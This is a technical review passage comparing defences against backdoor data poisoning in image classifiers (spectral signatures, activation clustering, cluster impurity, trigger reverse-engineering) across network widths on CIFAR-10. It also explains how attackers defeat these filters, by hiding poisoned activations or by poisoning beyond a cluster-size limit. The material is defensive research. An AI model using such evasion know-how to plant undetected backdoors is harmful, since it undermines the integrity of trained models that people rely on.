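| Small L shape, one | 79.4 / 12.1 | 54.2 / 14.6 | 89.4 / 13.8 | 89.0 / 35.4 | 100 / 8.4 |

The two networks differed most on the chessboard attack with nine source classes. Spectral signatures removed 98.7% of the 540 poisoned images with the wide network, leaving about 7, but only 16.9% with the compact network, leaving about 450. The compact network's result was no better than chance, since removing 1,000 of the target class's 5,540 images at random would have removed about 18% of the poisoned ones.

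Spectral signatures always removed 1,000 images, so even a perfect filter would have had to remove 400 to 500 clean ones to reach that total. Its FPR is therefore not very informative on its own, and the TPR is a better basis for comparing the networks. The TPR was lower on the compact network in all eighteen attacks, averaging 47%, compared with 89% on the wide network.

Xiang and colleagues report one figure per attack and width, with no repeated training runs, so any single difference could be partly luck. But if width made no difference, either network would be equally likely to do better on each attack, and the chance of the wide one doing better on all eighteen would be about 1 in 260,000. This is strong evidence that the wide network does better than the compact one, at least for these two networks, but the size of the gap on any one attack is uncertain.

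The gap between the two networks also grew with the number of source classes. On the wide network, the average TPR of spectral signatures rose from 81% with one source class to 91% with three and 96% with nine. On the compact network, it fell from 55% to 48% to 39%. Testing the filter only against attacks with one source class would therefore have underestimated the effect of width.

The trigger also affected how many poisoned images the filter caught. On the wide network, spectral signatures caught 98.2% of them when the attacker used the chessboard to turn cars into trucks, but only 49.8% when the attacker used the small cross with the same source class, target class and number of poisoned images. With the cross and one source class, switching to the compact network made little difference, because the filter was already missing half the poisoned images.

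Activation clustering also did worse on the compact network, mainly because it removed too many clean images. Its average TPR fell from 91% to 72%, while its average FPR rose from 5% to 31%. On the wide network, it often isolated the poisoned images almost perfectly, and it removed fewer than 1% of the clean images in the target class in fourteen of the eighteen attacks, compared with only two on the compact network. In most of the other attacks on the compact network, it removed between a quarter and a half of those images, which is about what one would expect from Chen and colleagues' figures for clean classes if k-means were separating clean images from each other.

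In the original car-and-truck attack, filtering with the compact network made the data slightly worse. Activation clustering removed 153 of the 500 poisoned images, but also 2,250 of the 5,000 real trucks. This raised the share of poisoned images in the "truck" class from 9% to 11%.

Cluster impurity showed the opposite pattern and did better with the compact network. With the wide network, BIC selected a single component for every class, so the filter had no separate group of poisoned images to test. With the compact network, the filter detected seventeen of the eighteen attacks, with an average TPR of 95% on those seventeen. The compact network also ranked the three defences in the same order as the 2019 test on ResNet-20, with cluster impurity first, activation clustering second and spectral signatures last. This agreement makes a fluke less likely, although the same team ran both tests.

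Cluster impurity worked well on the compact network except against the four-pixel trigger. In all three attacks that used this trigger, the filter caught at least 96% of the poisoned images but also removed between 44% and 56% of the real frogs. Its false positive rate averaged 2.5% for the other triggers.

### What was left of the backdoor after retraining

Catching most of the poisoned images is useful only if the backdoor is gone after retraining. Xiang and colleagues retrained on each filtered dataset with the same version of ResNet-18 they had used to filter it, then measured the ASR again. The last column below counts the attacks in which the ASR fell to 5% or less.

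| Filter | Network | Average TPR | Average FPR | Attacks stopped, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Wide | 89% | 10% | 12 |
| Spectral signatures | Compact | 47% | 15% | 3 |
| Activation clustering | Wide | 91% | 5% | 11 |
| Activation clustering | Compact | 72% | 31% | 9 |
| Cluster impurity | Wide | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Cluster impurity | Compact | 95% (17 attacks) | 11% (17 attacks) | 16 |

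When a filter failed, it often left the attack success rate (ASR) almost unchanged. With the chessboard pattern and nine source classes, spectral signatures lowered the ASR only from 99.1% to 98.9% on the compact network, but from 98.8% to 0.4% on the wide one.

The car-and-truck attack, which changes each pixel by at most 2 in 255, defeated all three filters when the compact network was used for both filtering and retraining. The ASR was 94.8% after spectral signatures, 99.3% after activation clustering and 98.5% after cluster impurity. On the wide network, spectral signatures reduced the ASR to 1.7%, but activation clustering left it at 26.7%.

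Filtering also failed on the wide network, where spectral signatures did not stop six attacks and activation clustering did not stop seven. Both filters did worst against the small cross, which they failed to stop at either width, regardless of the number of source classes. On the compact network, cluster impurity stopped all three attacks that used the cross.

Activation clustering stopped 11 attacks on the wide network and 9 on the compact one, but these counts understate the difference between the networks. The 5% limit is arbitrary, and three attacks on the wide network ended above it with ASRs of 5.5%, 7.0% and 10.2%. With a limit of 11%, the filter would have stopped 14 attacks on the wide network and still only 9 on the compact one. Spectral signatures would have stopped 13 attacks on the wide network instead of 12, and still 3 on the compact one.

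In two of those near misses, both with the L-shaped trigger, activation clustering left almost the same number of poisoned images at the two widths, so the count depends on more than how well the filter worked.

| L-shaped trigger | Network | Poisoned images left | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source class | Wide | 53 | 7.0% |
| One source class | Compact | 55 | 0.7% |
| Three source classes | Wide | 73 | 10.2% |
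| Three source classes | Compact | 76 | 1.1% |

The compact network seems to have learned less from the poisoned images that the filter missed. The evidence is weak because each figure comes from one training run, but it is consistent with the transformer experiment in which narrower models needed more poisoned images to learn the trigger. A compact network might therefore be worse for finding poisoned images but less affected by the ones a filter misses.

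Separating these effects would require filtering with one width and retraining with the other, a test that Xiang and colleagues do not report. The most interesting combination for spectral signatures and activation clustering would be filtering with the wide network and then training the compact one. In the car-and-truck attack, for instance, spectral signatures on the wide network left only 9 poisoned images in the data that the compact network would then learn from.

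How many poisoned images must remain for the attack to survive also depends heavily on the trigger. On the compact network with nine source classes, activation clustering left 216 poisoned images with the small cross, and the ASR after retraining was 94.1%. Spectral signatures left 294 with the small square, and the ASR was only 3.1%. A filter can therefore miss more than half the poisoned images and still stop the attack, so neither the TPR nor the final ASR alone is enough to judge a filter.

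Removing too many clean images did less damage than one might expect from the high FPRs. After activation clustering on the compact network, clean accuracy was between 89.7% and 90.9%, close to the 90.4% to 91.3% of the networks trained on unpoisoned data. But clean accuracy is an average over all ten classes, and the filter removed images only from the truck class, so a large loss of accuracy on trucks would barely change the average. CIFAR-10 also has 5,000 training images per class, and a defender with a few hundred per class could lose far fewer before accuracy suffered.

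### Without being told the target class

A real defender first has to work out whether there is an attack, and in which class. Spectral signatures has no test for this, and in its original form it removes images from every class. Removing 1,000 from each would discard 10,000 images, a fifth of CIFAR-10's training set, and the great majority would be clean.

For activation clustering, Xiang and colleagues used the Silhouette score because Chen and colleagues' preferred method requires a lot of extra training. The suggested threshold of 0.10 to 0.15 was useless on CIFAR-10. Xiang and colleagues trained six wide networks on clean data, and all six would have raised a false alarm because at least one class in each scored 0.35 or more. To avoid false alarms, they had to raise the threshold to 0.52 for the wide network and 0.29 for the compact one.

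| Filter | Network | Correct target class | Wrong target class | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Wide | 7 | 0 | 11 |
| Activation clustering | Compact | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Cluster impurity | Wide | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Cluster impurity | Compact | 17 | 0 | 1 |

Activation clustering was much better at detecting attacks on the compact network but worse at removing the poisoned images there. With the chessboard and nine source classes, for example, it correctly singled out the "truck" class on the compact network but then removed 42% of the clean images and only 23% of the poisoned ones. On the wide network, it did not detect the attack, although it would have removed 98% of the poisoned images and no clean ones if it had.

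Together, the detection and retraining results show that activation clustering would have stopped seven attacks on each network without being told the target class. When told the class, it could stop eleven attacks on the wide network and nine on the compact one, but on its own it detected only seven of the eleven and picked the wrong class in two of the nine.

Cluster impurity's 16 successes on the compact network already include detection, so they need no such correction. However, they depend on the threshold. Xiang and colleagues set it at 0.65 for the compact ResNet-18 but at 0.2 in their 2019 test on ResNet-20, although both networks were narrow and both tests used CIFAR-10.

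## Why do some filters fail on compact networks and others on wide ones?

Spectral signatures and activation clustering look for poisoned images along the directions in which a class's activations vary most. On the compact ResNet-18, the trigger often changed the activations too little to show up in those directions. Cluster impurity failed on the wide network because it never chose more than one cluster. Its rule for choosing the number of clusters penalises each extra cluster too heavily when activation vectors are long. Width contributes to both failures only by changing the strength of the trigger's signal and the length of the last activation vector, which other features of a network can also change.

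### How far apart the groups have to be

Tran and colleagues guarantee that spectral signatures will work if the average activations of the poisoned and clean images are at least 8.1σ apart, when one image in eleven is poisoned. The guarantee comes from the way two groups combine. Let Δ be the vector from one group's average to the other's, and let Σ₁ and Σ₂ be the covariance matrices of the clean and the poisoned images, which record how much each group varies in every direction. The covariance of the whole class is then

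Σ = (1 − ε)Σ₁ + εΣ₂ + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

where ε is the poisoned share. The first two terms are the natural variation within the groups. The last term adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)|Δ|² along the line joining the two averages, and nothing at right angles to it. With ε = 1/11, it adds 0.083|Δ|². This exceeds σ², the largest natural variance in any direction, once the gap is more than about 3.5σ. Between 3.5σ and 8.1σ the filter has a reasonable chance of working, but no guarantee.

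The gaps in practice seem to fall in this range. Tran and colleagues published enough statistics to calculate the gap for two of their attacks. Assuming 500 poisoned images in each, it was about 5.6σ for cars labelled "cat" and about 4.0σ for planes labelled "bird". Spectral signatures removed nearly all the poisoned images in both cases.

The same filter failed when they ran it on the raw pixels. Photographs of the same class differ from each other far more than a small trigger changes them, so the network has to amplify the trigger before the filter can find it. They attribute this amplification to training, which strengthens whatever responds to the trigger because the trigger predicts the label almost perfectly. They expected amplification in over-parameterised networks, which have more weights than they need to fit the data.

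*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes two versions of this idea. In one, the trigger's signal must be very strong to outweigh everything in the image that points to the true class. In the other, the network learns a shortcut for triggered images that has little to do with the features it uses for ordinary ones, so the two groups need not have similar internal representations.

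In both versions, training tends to separate cars with a chessboard from real trucks but doesn't have to, so the separation could easily vary from one network to another. To fit its training data, the network only has to give a car with a chessboard a higher score for "truck" than for "car". It would do this equally well if it gave that car exactly the same activations as a real truck.

If spare weights allow a network to amplify the trigger, the gap between poisoned and clean images should be larger on wide networks. Xiang and colleagues saw a pattern consistent with this when they plotted the activations for the six attacks with three source classes along the two directions of greatest variation. On the wide ResNet-18, the poisoned images formed a clearly separate group. On the compact one, they mostly overlapped with the clean images, except in the small-square attack, where spectral signatures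 caught 87% of the poisoned images.

But the narrow network in Tran's experiments had only about 0.46 million weights by calculation, not many more than the 0.3 million of the compact ResNet-18. A small network can therefore amplify some triggers enough. The two teams used different triggers and different layers, so it isn't clear which difference explains the opposite results.

### Filtering no better than chance

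A filter with no information about which images are poisoned has equal true and false positive rates. If spectral signatures had picked its 1,000 images at random in the 2020 comparison, both rates would have been about 18.1% with nine source classes and 17.9% with three. About 95% of random draws would give a true positive rate between 15% and 21%.

Four of the eighteen attacks on the compact network came out at or very near this level.

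| Attack on the compact network | TPR | FPR | Expected from random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small cross, three source classes | 16.5% | 18.4% | 17.9% |
| Chessboard, nine source classes | 16.9% | 18.3% | 18.1% |
| One pixel in four, nine source classes | 18.0% | 18.2% | 18.1% |
| Small cross, nine source classes | 21.3% | 17.8% | 18.1% |

Activation clustering fails differently, because k-means always divides a class in two. It searches for the split that most reduces the average squared distance between the images and the centre of their cluster. If the two clusters hold shares w and 1 − w of the class and their averages are a distance g apart, the reduction is w(1 − w)g². This is 0.25g² for an even split, but only 0.083g² for one that isolates poisoned images making up one eleventh of the class. To be isolated, the poisoned images therefore have to be about 1.7 times as far from the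 clean ones as two natural halves of the class are from each other. Otherwise k-means achieves a larger reduction by separating, say, side views of lorries from front views.

The defender then removes the smaller group of clean images, along with any poisoned ones in it. The FPR should therefore be close to the 30 to 50% that a clean class loses, and Xiang and colleagues measured rates of 35 to 45% in ten of the eighteen attacks on the compact network. They also explain that the target class has several natural subgroups and the poisoned images are too close to them.

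Variety within a class is harmless if the gap is large enough. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class and added poisoned cars to it. Spectral signatures removed every poisoned image in all eight tests, even though the merged class was more varied than either original class.

None of this explains why, as the number of source classes rose, spectral signatures did worse on the compact network but better on the wide one. Perhaps poisoned images from many classes have only the trigger in common, so the filter depends more on how strongly the network amplifies it. Nobody appears to have tested this.

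### Poisoned images that stand out in a less obvious direction

The compact network gave poisoned and clean images different activations, even where spectral signatures failed to tell them apart. With the chessboard and nine source classes, spectral signatures did no better than chance on this network, but cluster impurity removed 96.5% of the poisoned images and no clean ones. Cluster impurity removes whole components of a mixture, so the mixture must have put nearly all the poisoned images into components of their own. The blurring only helped to decide which components to remove.

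Spectral signatures uses only the direction of greatest variation in the activations, and activation clustering, as Xiang's team ran it, uses the top ten directions. Cluster impurity uses all 64 activation values and lets each component have its own shape.

Suppose that clean activations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.5 in another, and that the trigger moves an image by 3 in the second direction. The clean and poisoned images are then six standard deviations apart in the second direction and hardly overlap. But if one image in eleven is poisoned, the variance there rises only from 0.25 to about 1, compared with 100 in the first direction. Spectral signatures would project the activations onto the first direction and miss the poisoned images, while a mixture model whose clusters have flexible shapes could separate the two groups easily.

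So the compact network probably did represent the trigger, but less strongly relative to the natural variation among the images. This is still consistent with larger networks amplifying triggers more. It also means a better filter might succeed on the same compact network.

Qi and colleagues provide some evidence that a filter can work on a compact network. They tested six ordinary attacks on ResNet-20, another network that ends in 64 numbers, training it on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images. Spectral signatures removed between 54% and 98% of the poisoned images. SPECTRE, a 2021 refinement that estimates the variation among clean images and corrects for it, removed between 96% and 100%. These figures are averages over three training runs, so they are more reliable than the single runs in the 2020 comparison. The team also trained each network with and without random changes to the images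 and reported whichever result was better for the defence, so a defender who doesn't know which to choose might do worse.

The simple filters also worked on a third narrow network, in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026). Its three residual blocks have 32, 64 and 128 channels, which works out to about 0.3 million weights, nearly the same as the compact ResNet-18. The trigger was a solid 3 by 3 patch near the corner of CIFAR-10 images. With 1% of the training set poisoned, activation clustering caught an average of 91.6% of the poisoned images over five training runs.

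That trigger is much more visible than a chessboard pattern that changes pixels by 2. Tamang also used the activations before the network averaged them over the image, which gives 8,192 numbers per image instead of 128. A patch that is always in the same corner may stand out more clearly before averaging, so the choice of layer and trigger may explain the result as much as the network's size does.

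### The price of a second cluster

Cluster impurity can detect poisoned images in directions that the other filters miss, but it needs at least two components to do so. It chooses the number of components that gives the lowest BIC, which is p ln n − 2 ln L. Each extra component adds

p = d + d(d + 1)/2 + 1

values to estimate when the activation vectors have d numbers. The d values give the component's centre, the d(d + 1)/2 values give its shape, and the last one gives its share of the images. To lower the BIC, the component must therefore raise the log-likelihood by more than p ln n / 2, or p ln n / 2n per image.

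The following figures are for a class of 5,500 images, as in the car-and-truck example, and are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. A rise of one nat means the mixture makes an image about 2.7 times as likely.

| Length of activation vector | Extra values to estimate | Rise needed per image | Rise needed per activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 (compact ResNet-18) | 2,145 | 1.7 nats | 0.03 nats |
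| 512 (wide ResNet-18) | 131,841 | 103 nats | 0.20 nats |
| 1,280 (MobileNetV2) | 821,121 | 643 nats | 0.50 nats |

A longer vector has more numbers that can each improve the fit. But the number of values to estimate grows with the square of the vector's length, d, so the required rise per activation still grows roughly in proportion to d.

A simple calculation shows how demanding this is. It assumes that the whole improvement comes from the 500 poisoned images, and that they differ from the rest of the class only in being more tightly grouped. With 64 activations, a second component improves the BIC if the poisoned images are about half as spread out as the whole class in every direction. With 512, they would have to be about 15 times less spread out, and with 1,280, about 400 times. Real groups also differ in their centres and in other aspects of their shape, so these numbers are only rough,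 but they help explain why using BIC led to one component for every class on the wide network. Xiang and colleagues give the same reason in general terms, that the mixture has far more values to estimate than the class has images.

Cluster impurity failed on the wide network even though the network separated the poisoned images so well that they formed a distinct group in a two-dimensional plot. An obvious remedy would be to compress the activations before fitting the mixture. If each image is reduced to 10 numbers, a second component needs to improve the fit by only 0.05 nats per image. Xiang's team ran cluster impurity only on the full vectors, so the method's failure on wide networks may be fairly easy to fix.

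Compression is risky on compact networks because it may discard the direction in which the trigger lies. Those networks already have short vectors, so the defender can leave them uncompressed. Collecting more data is less practical than compression. The class would need more than 50,000 images, ten times as many as a CIFAR-10 class has, to bring the penalty per activation at a vector length of 512 down to its level at 64.

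Forcing the filter to use two components would not be reliable either. A group of 500 images cannot determine a shape in 512 dimensions, because 500 points have no variance in at least 13 directions. Software for fitting mixtures usually adds a small amount of variance to avoid this problem, but the result can then depend on how much it adds.

### A small network with long activation vectors

MobileNetV2 has few weights but a very long activation vector, so it can help show which of these two properties affects each filter. Xiang and colleagues ran the filters on it for the six attacks with three source classes, and also on DenseNet, where each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block.

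The attacks worked on DenseNet as well as on MobileNetV2, with an ASR between 94.7% and 99.7%. (This again takes ASR and clean accuracy in the opposite order to the table's caption, since otherwise poisoning would have raised MobileNetV2's clean accuracy from 93.8% to 99.9%.)

The table below gives averages over the same six attacks for all four networks, with the TPR first and the FPR second.

| Network | Weights | Length of last activation vector | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | Attacks detected by cluster impurity |
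|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact ResNet-18 | about 0.3 million | 64 | 48% / 15% | 75% / 29% | 6 of 6 |
| MobileNetV2 | just over 2 million | 1,280 | 30% / 17% | 65% / 25% | 0 of 6 |
| Wide ResNet-18 | about 11 million | 512 | 91% / 9% | 93% / 5% | 0 of 6 |
| DenseNet | not given | not given | 65% / 13% | 75% / 23% | 0 of 6 |

As the BIC calculation predicts, cluster impurity worked with 64 activations and failed with 512 and 1,280. On MobileNetV2, BIC again selected a single component for the target class in every attack. Cluster impurity therefore succeeded on the compact ResNet-18 because the activation vector was short, not because the network had few weights.

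Results from the other two filters show that long vectors don't make poisoned images stand out. MobileNetV2 has the longest vector of the three networks whose size is known, yet spectral signatures did worse on it than on the compact ResNet-18 in five of the six attacks. MobileNetV2's last layer expands 320 channels to 1,280, but this expansion can't add information about the trigger.

A shortage of weights explains these results better, but not completely. MobileNetV2 has about seven times as many weights as the compact ResNet-18, so it should have done somewhat better, but it did worse. Total weight count is probably too crude a measure, and a network's design and where it is narrow may matter more. The DenseNet result adds little because DenseNet comes in many sizes and Xiang's team doesn't give the settings it used.

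On MobileNetV2, spectral signatures sometimes did far worse than random removal, which would have caught about 107 of the 600 poisoned images. It caught 46 with the small cross, 16 with the L shape and 6 with the trigger that brightens one pixel in four. This can happen if the direction of greatest variation separates different kinds of clean images while the poisoned ones sit in the middle. The poisoned images are then close to the average, so the filter scores them as the most typical members of the class. Filtering is then worse than doing nothing, because it removes so many clean images that the poisoned share of the rest goes up.

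The choice of trigger had a large effect on these networks too. On DenseNet, activation clustering removed 78% of the poisoned images and no clean ones when the trigger brightened one pixel in four. With the L-shaped trigger, it removed 22% of the poisoned images and 49% of the clean ones.

### Thresholds that do not carry over

A filter can separate the images well and still fail because its threshold is wrong for the network. The clearest example is the threshold on activation clustering's Silhouette score. Xiang and colleagues found that the highest score for any class of clean CIFAR-10 data was 0.52 on the wide ResNet-18, 0.29 on the compact ResNet-18, 0.24 on DenseNet and 0.23 on MobileNetV2. In the original test of activation clustering, on clean handwritten digits, the highest score was 0.11.

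A threshold that avoids false alarms on MobileNetV2 would raise one on every clean wide ResNet-18 in the experiment. Raising the threshold to suit the wide networks would miss most attacks on other networks, except those that produced unusually clear clusters. The score also varied a lot between training runs. The six wide networks trained on clean data had maximum scores of 0.35, 0.36, 0.37, 0.42, 0.51 and 0.51, so a defender who calibrated the threshold on the first would have had false alarms on the other five.

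A defender with no data known to be clean can't calibrate a threshold this way. Cluster impurity has the same problem, since Xiang's team used a threshold of 0.65 for the compact ResNet-18, but 0.46 for DenseNet and 0.36 for MobileNetV2.

Tamang used a different rule, which treats the smaller cluster as poisoned only if it contains at most 35% of the class. On clean CIFAR-10 data, three of five training runs produced no false alarms. The other two flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images, although the five runs differed only in their random seed.

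An attacker can also get round a limit on cluster size by poisoning more images, and the CIFAR-10 results show the effect.

| Share of training set poisoned | Poisoned share of target class | ASR | Clustering TPR | Spectral AUROC | Highest possible AUROC (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.934 | 0.96 |
| 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 0.811 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0% | 0.545 | 0.78 |

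AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Tamang converted the scores into ranks within each class before comparing them across classes. The highest-ranked clean images in other classes would then tie with poisoned ones, so even a perfect filter could not reach 1. Most of the fall from 0.934 to 0.811 comes from this lower maximum rather than from worse separation of poisoned and clean images.

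The collapse at 10% poisoning is real, and for activation clustering the likely reason is the 35% limit. Half the target class was poisoned, so a correct split would have produced two clusters of equal size, and the rule would have flagged neither. Tamang doesn't explain why spectral signatures failed, but the filter's scoring method accounts for it. If a fraction ε of the class is poisoned and the averages of the poisoned and clean groups are |Δ| apart, the class average lies on the line between them, (1 − ε)|Δ| from the poisoned average and ε|Δ| from the clean one. When 1 image in 11 is poisoned, the poisoned group is ten times as far away as the clean one, and because the filter squares the distance, its typical score is about 100 times as high. When a third of the class is poisoned, the ratio of the scores is 4. At one half it is 1, and the scores can't distinguish the groups however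 far apart they are. This is why the guarantee that Tran and colleagues prove applies only when ε is below one half.

This failure occurred on a small network, but the network's size did not cause it. The same filters worked well on that network at a 1% poisoning rate. Someone who tested them only at the highest rate could easily have concluded that they don't work on compact networks.

### Attacks that keep the groups together

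All the filters described so far depend on poisoned images having different activations from clean ones, and an attacker can try to prevent this. Spectral signatures missed most of the correctly labelled poisoned images in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020), an early sign that such attempts could succeed.

Qi and colleagues designed two attacks that use only poisoned data to reduce the separation. They tested them on three networks with very different activation lengths. VGG-16, an older convolutional design, is wide, with 512 filters in its last layers and, by calculation, about 15 million weights. The first number in each pair below is for the attack that blends a faint picture into the image, and the second is for the one that adds small patches.

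| Network | Length of last activation vector | ASR without a defence | Removed by spectral signatures | Removed by activation clustering | Removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 64 | 76.5%, 97.5% | 13.3%, 10.0% | 0%, 0% | 6.9%, 0% |
| VGG-16 | 512 | 74.0%, 63.6% | 59.3%, 53.3% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 1,280 | 72.2%, 96.4% | 3.3%, 2.7% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poisoned images in every ordinary attack on ResNet-20, but it was nearly useless against these two attacks. Retraining ResNet-20 on data filtered with spectral signatures still left an ASR of 62% for the blended attack and 93% for the patches. No network width would have made activation clustering or SPECTRE effective against these attacks.

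Spectral signatures was the exception, because it still removed more than half the poisoned images on VGG-16. Removing images at random would have caught about 4% of them, so the filter did much better than chance on VGG-16, somewhat better on ResNet-20 and slightly worse than chance on MobileNetV2. Two years earlier, Xiang's team had also found that it worked best on the wide network, then the narrow one, then MobileNetV2. They used different attacks, so their result is good evidence that the pattern isn't peculiar to the 2020 experiment. It doesn't isolate width, however, because VGG-16 and ResNet-20 also differ in depth and design.

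The attacks do not make poisoned and clean activations identical. When Qi and colleagues used the true labels to find the flat boundary that best separated the two groups, they could still see a difference. A defender doesn't have those labels, but a better filter might be able to use the remaining difference. The attacks also became easier to detect when the number of mislabelled images rose to around 1,000.

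Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) provide the most recent measurements of separation in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*. They compared how strongly ten attacks separated the activations on four datasets. To check whether the results depended on the network, they ranked the eight attacks that they had trained on all three network designs. The rankings on ResNet-18 and VGG-16 agreed well, with a Kendall correlation of 0.73, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. For ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, the correlation was only 0.35. Part of the disagreement arose because some attacks worked much less well on the transformer, and a barely learned backdoor leaves little trace in a network's activations.

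Both of those convolutional networks are wide in their standard forms, so the agreement doesn't show that the ranking would hold on a compact one. The ranking also depends on how separation is measured. Tajalli and colleagues used one measure based on clusters and another based on the overall shift between clean and triggered images, and the two often ranked the attacks differently.

Avoiding separation can also make an attack unreliable. In a rerun of both 2022 attacks on ResNet-18 with 0.3% of the training images poisoned, the patch version had an attack success rate (ASR) of 92% on CIFAR-10 but less than 3% on each of the other three datasets. The blended version was steadier, with an ASR between 54% and 88%. With 5% of the images poisoned, the patch version reached only 20 to 67%, while the simple BadNets attack, which doesn't try to hide in the activations, reached almost 100% on all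 four datasets.

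## Does searching for the trigger avoid the dependence on width?

The fourth defence in the 2020 comparison worked about equally well with the wide and the compact ResNet-18. It tries to reconstruct the trigger instead of looking for poisoned images among the activations. It then subtracts the reconstruction from the training images and removes those whose predicted class changes. Xiang and colleagues introduced this form of trigger reverse engineering themselves.

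### Adding and subtracting a pattern

In the car-and-truck attack, adding the chessboard makes the network classify cars as trucks. Subtracting the chessboard from a poisoned image restores the original photograph, which the network should classify as a car despite its "truck" label. The network should still classify a real truck as a truck after the same subtraction.

The defender knows neither the trigger nor the classes involved, and so has to search every ordered pair of classes, of which CIFAR-10 has 90. For a possible source class s and target class t, the search looks for a pattern v that maximises

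J(v) = mean of log(1 − pₜ(x − v)) over images labelled t + λ × mean of log pₜ(x + v) over images labelled s

where pₜ(x) is the probability that the network gives to class t for an image x. The addition term, the one multiplied by λ, is high when adding v to cars makes the network confident that they are trucks. The subtraction term is high when images labelled "truck" no longer look like trucks after v is subtracted. The weight λ sets the balance between the terms, and its default value is 1.

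The search starts with v = 0 and repeatedly moves v a small step in the direction that raises J fastest. It stops as soon as adding v makes the network classify at least 95% of the images labelled s as t, which keeps the pattern small.

The subtraction term is included for cleansing. An earlier defence, for networks that are already trained, used only the addition term. Xiang and colleagues tested cleansing a training set with the patterns that defence finds, using the wide network and the six attacks with one source class.

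| Trigger | TPR, addition term only | TPR, both terms |
|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 0% | 94.8% |
| One pixel in four | 63.0% | 97.2% |
| Small cross | 3.8% | 95.6% |
| Small square | 43.8% | 92.8% |
| Four pixels | 58.4% | 83.0% |
| Small L shape | 96.0% | 98.6% |

When the search used the addition term alone, it found only a patch of the chessboard. Adding that patch to images of cars was enough to make the network classify them as trucks. Subtracting it from the poisoned images left the rest of the chessboard in place, so the network still classified them as trucks.

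### Testing whether one class is too easy to reach

Without a backdoor, a single pattern should need to be fairly large to make the network classify 95% of one class's images as another class. With a backdoor, a much smaller pattern is enough for the backdoor's own source and target classes. The detection test checks whether a suspiciously small pattern is enough to turn images into any class.

1. Measure the size of each of the 90 patterns as the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, and take the reciprocal. A pattern of size 0.3 gives 3.3, for example, and one of size 2 gives 0.5.
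2. For each class c, set aside the nine reciprocals of patterns that lead to c. Fit a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the other 81.
3. Let r be the largest of the nine, and G(r) the share of the fitted distribution below it. Compute p_c = 1 − G(r)⁹, the probability that nine draws from the distribution would include one at least as large as r.
4. Take the smallest p_c and correct it for having tested ten classes: p = 1 − (1 − p_c)¹⁰.
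5. If p is below 0.05, conclude that there is an attack on the class with the smallest p_c, and use the smallest pattern leading to that class as the estimate of the trigger.

Steps 3 and 4 together give p = 1 − G(r)⁹⁰, so a reciprocal must exceed about 99.94% of the fitted distribution to raise an alarm.

To cleanse the data, the defender subtracts the estimated trigger from every image labelled with the target class, removes each image that the network no longer assigns to that class, and retrains on the rest.

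### Why width should matter less

This procedure uses only the network's class probabilities, so it doesn't depend on whether the last activation vector has 64 numbers or 512, or on whether the poisoned images form a separate group in it. On any network where the attack works, at least one small pattern makes the network classify cars as trucks, because the trigger does.

The detection test also adjusts to the network. If every pattern were half as large on a compact network as on a wide one, all the reciprocals would double, the fitted Gamma distribution would stretch by the same factor, and p would stay the same. A defender can therefore use the 0.05 threshold at any width, whereas activation clustering and cluster impurity needed a new threshold for each network.

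Width can still matter if the network is too narrow to learn the trigger from the poisoned images. In the transformer experiment with 1% poisoning, a search on the two narrower models would probably have found no trigger, because they had barely learned it. The cleansing rule could also depend on width, because it removes any clean image that changes class when the pattern is subtracted. This will happen more often on a network with less confident classifications.

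### Eighteen attacks, two widths

The search detected all eighteen attacks on both ResNets and identified the right target class each time. The average TPR was 95.6% on each network. The FPR was low on both but nearly twice as high on the compact network.

| Source classes | TPR, wide | TPR, compact | FPR, wide | FPR, compact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 94% | 95% | 5.2% | 12.5% |
| Three | 97% | 96% | 3.9% | 5.6% |
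| Nine | 96% | 95% | 2.9% | 4.7% |
| All eighteen attacks | 96% | 96% | 4.0% | 7.6% |

The compact network had the higher FPR in fourteen of the eighteen attacks. If width made no difference, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 3% of the time, so the difference is probably real. Xiang and colleagues don't explain it. The compact network's clean images may lie closer to the boundaries between classes, so that subtracting even a small pattern pushes more of them across.

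The worst case was the car-and-truck attack on the compact network, where the FPR was 20.9%. The defence removed 468 of the 500 poisoned images, but also 1,045 of the 5,000 real trucks. On the wide network, it removed 474 poisoned images and 420 real trucks.

After retraining, the highest ASR in any attack was 4.9% on the wide network and 3.1% on the compact one. The defence therefore stopped all eighteen attacks at both widths by the 5% standard used earlier. None of the three rival filters stopped all eighteen at either width. Clean accuracy after retraining averaged 92.3% on the wide network, slightly above the average for networks trained on unpoisoned data. On the compact network it averaged 90.2%, about 0.6 points below that average.

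The defence also worked on the two other network designs. The averages below are for the six attacks with three source classes.

| Network | Spectral signatures, TPR | Trigger search, TPR | Trigger search, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact ResNet-18 | 48% | 96% | 6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 30% | 96% | 9% |
| Wide ResNet-18 | 91% | 97% | 4% |
| DenseNet | 65% | 92% | 8% |

The contrast was greatest on MobileNetV2 with the trigger that brightens one pixel in four, where the trigger search caught 595 of the 600 poisoned images and spectral signatures caught only 6.

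Xiang and colleagues ran the detection test on 24 networks trained on clean CIFAR-10 data, six of each design, and had one false alarm, on a wide ResNet-18. A test with a threshold of 0.05 should give about 1.2 false alarms on 24 clean networks, so the threshold seems to work as intended in their experiments.

As with the rival filters, each figure comes from one training run. The six triggers also suit the method well, because all are small changes that the attacker adds to the pixel values, the kind of change the search looks for.

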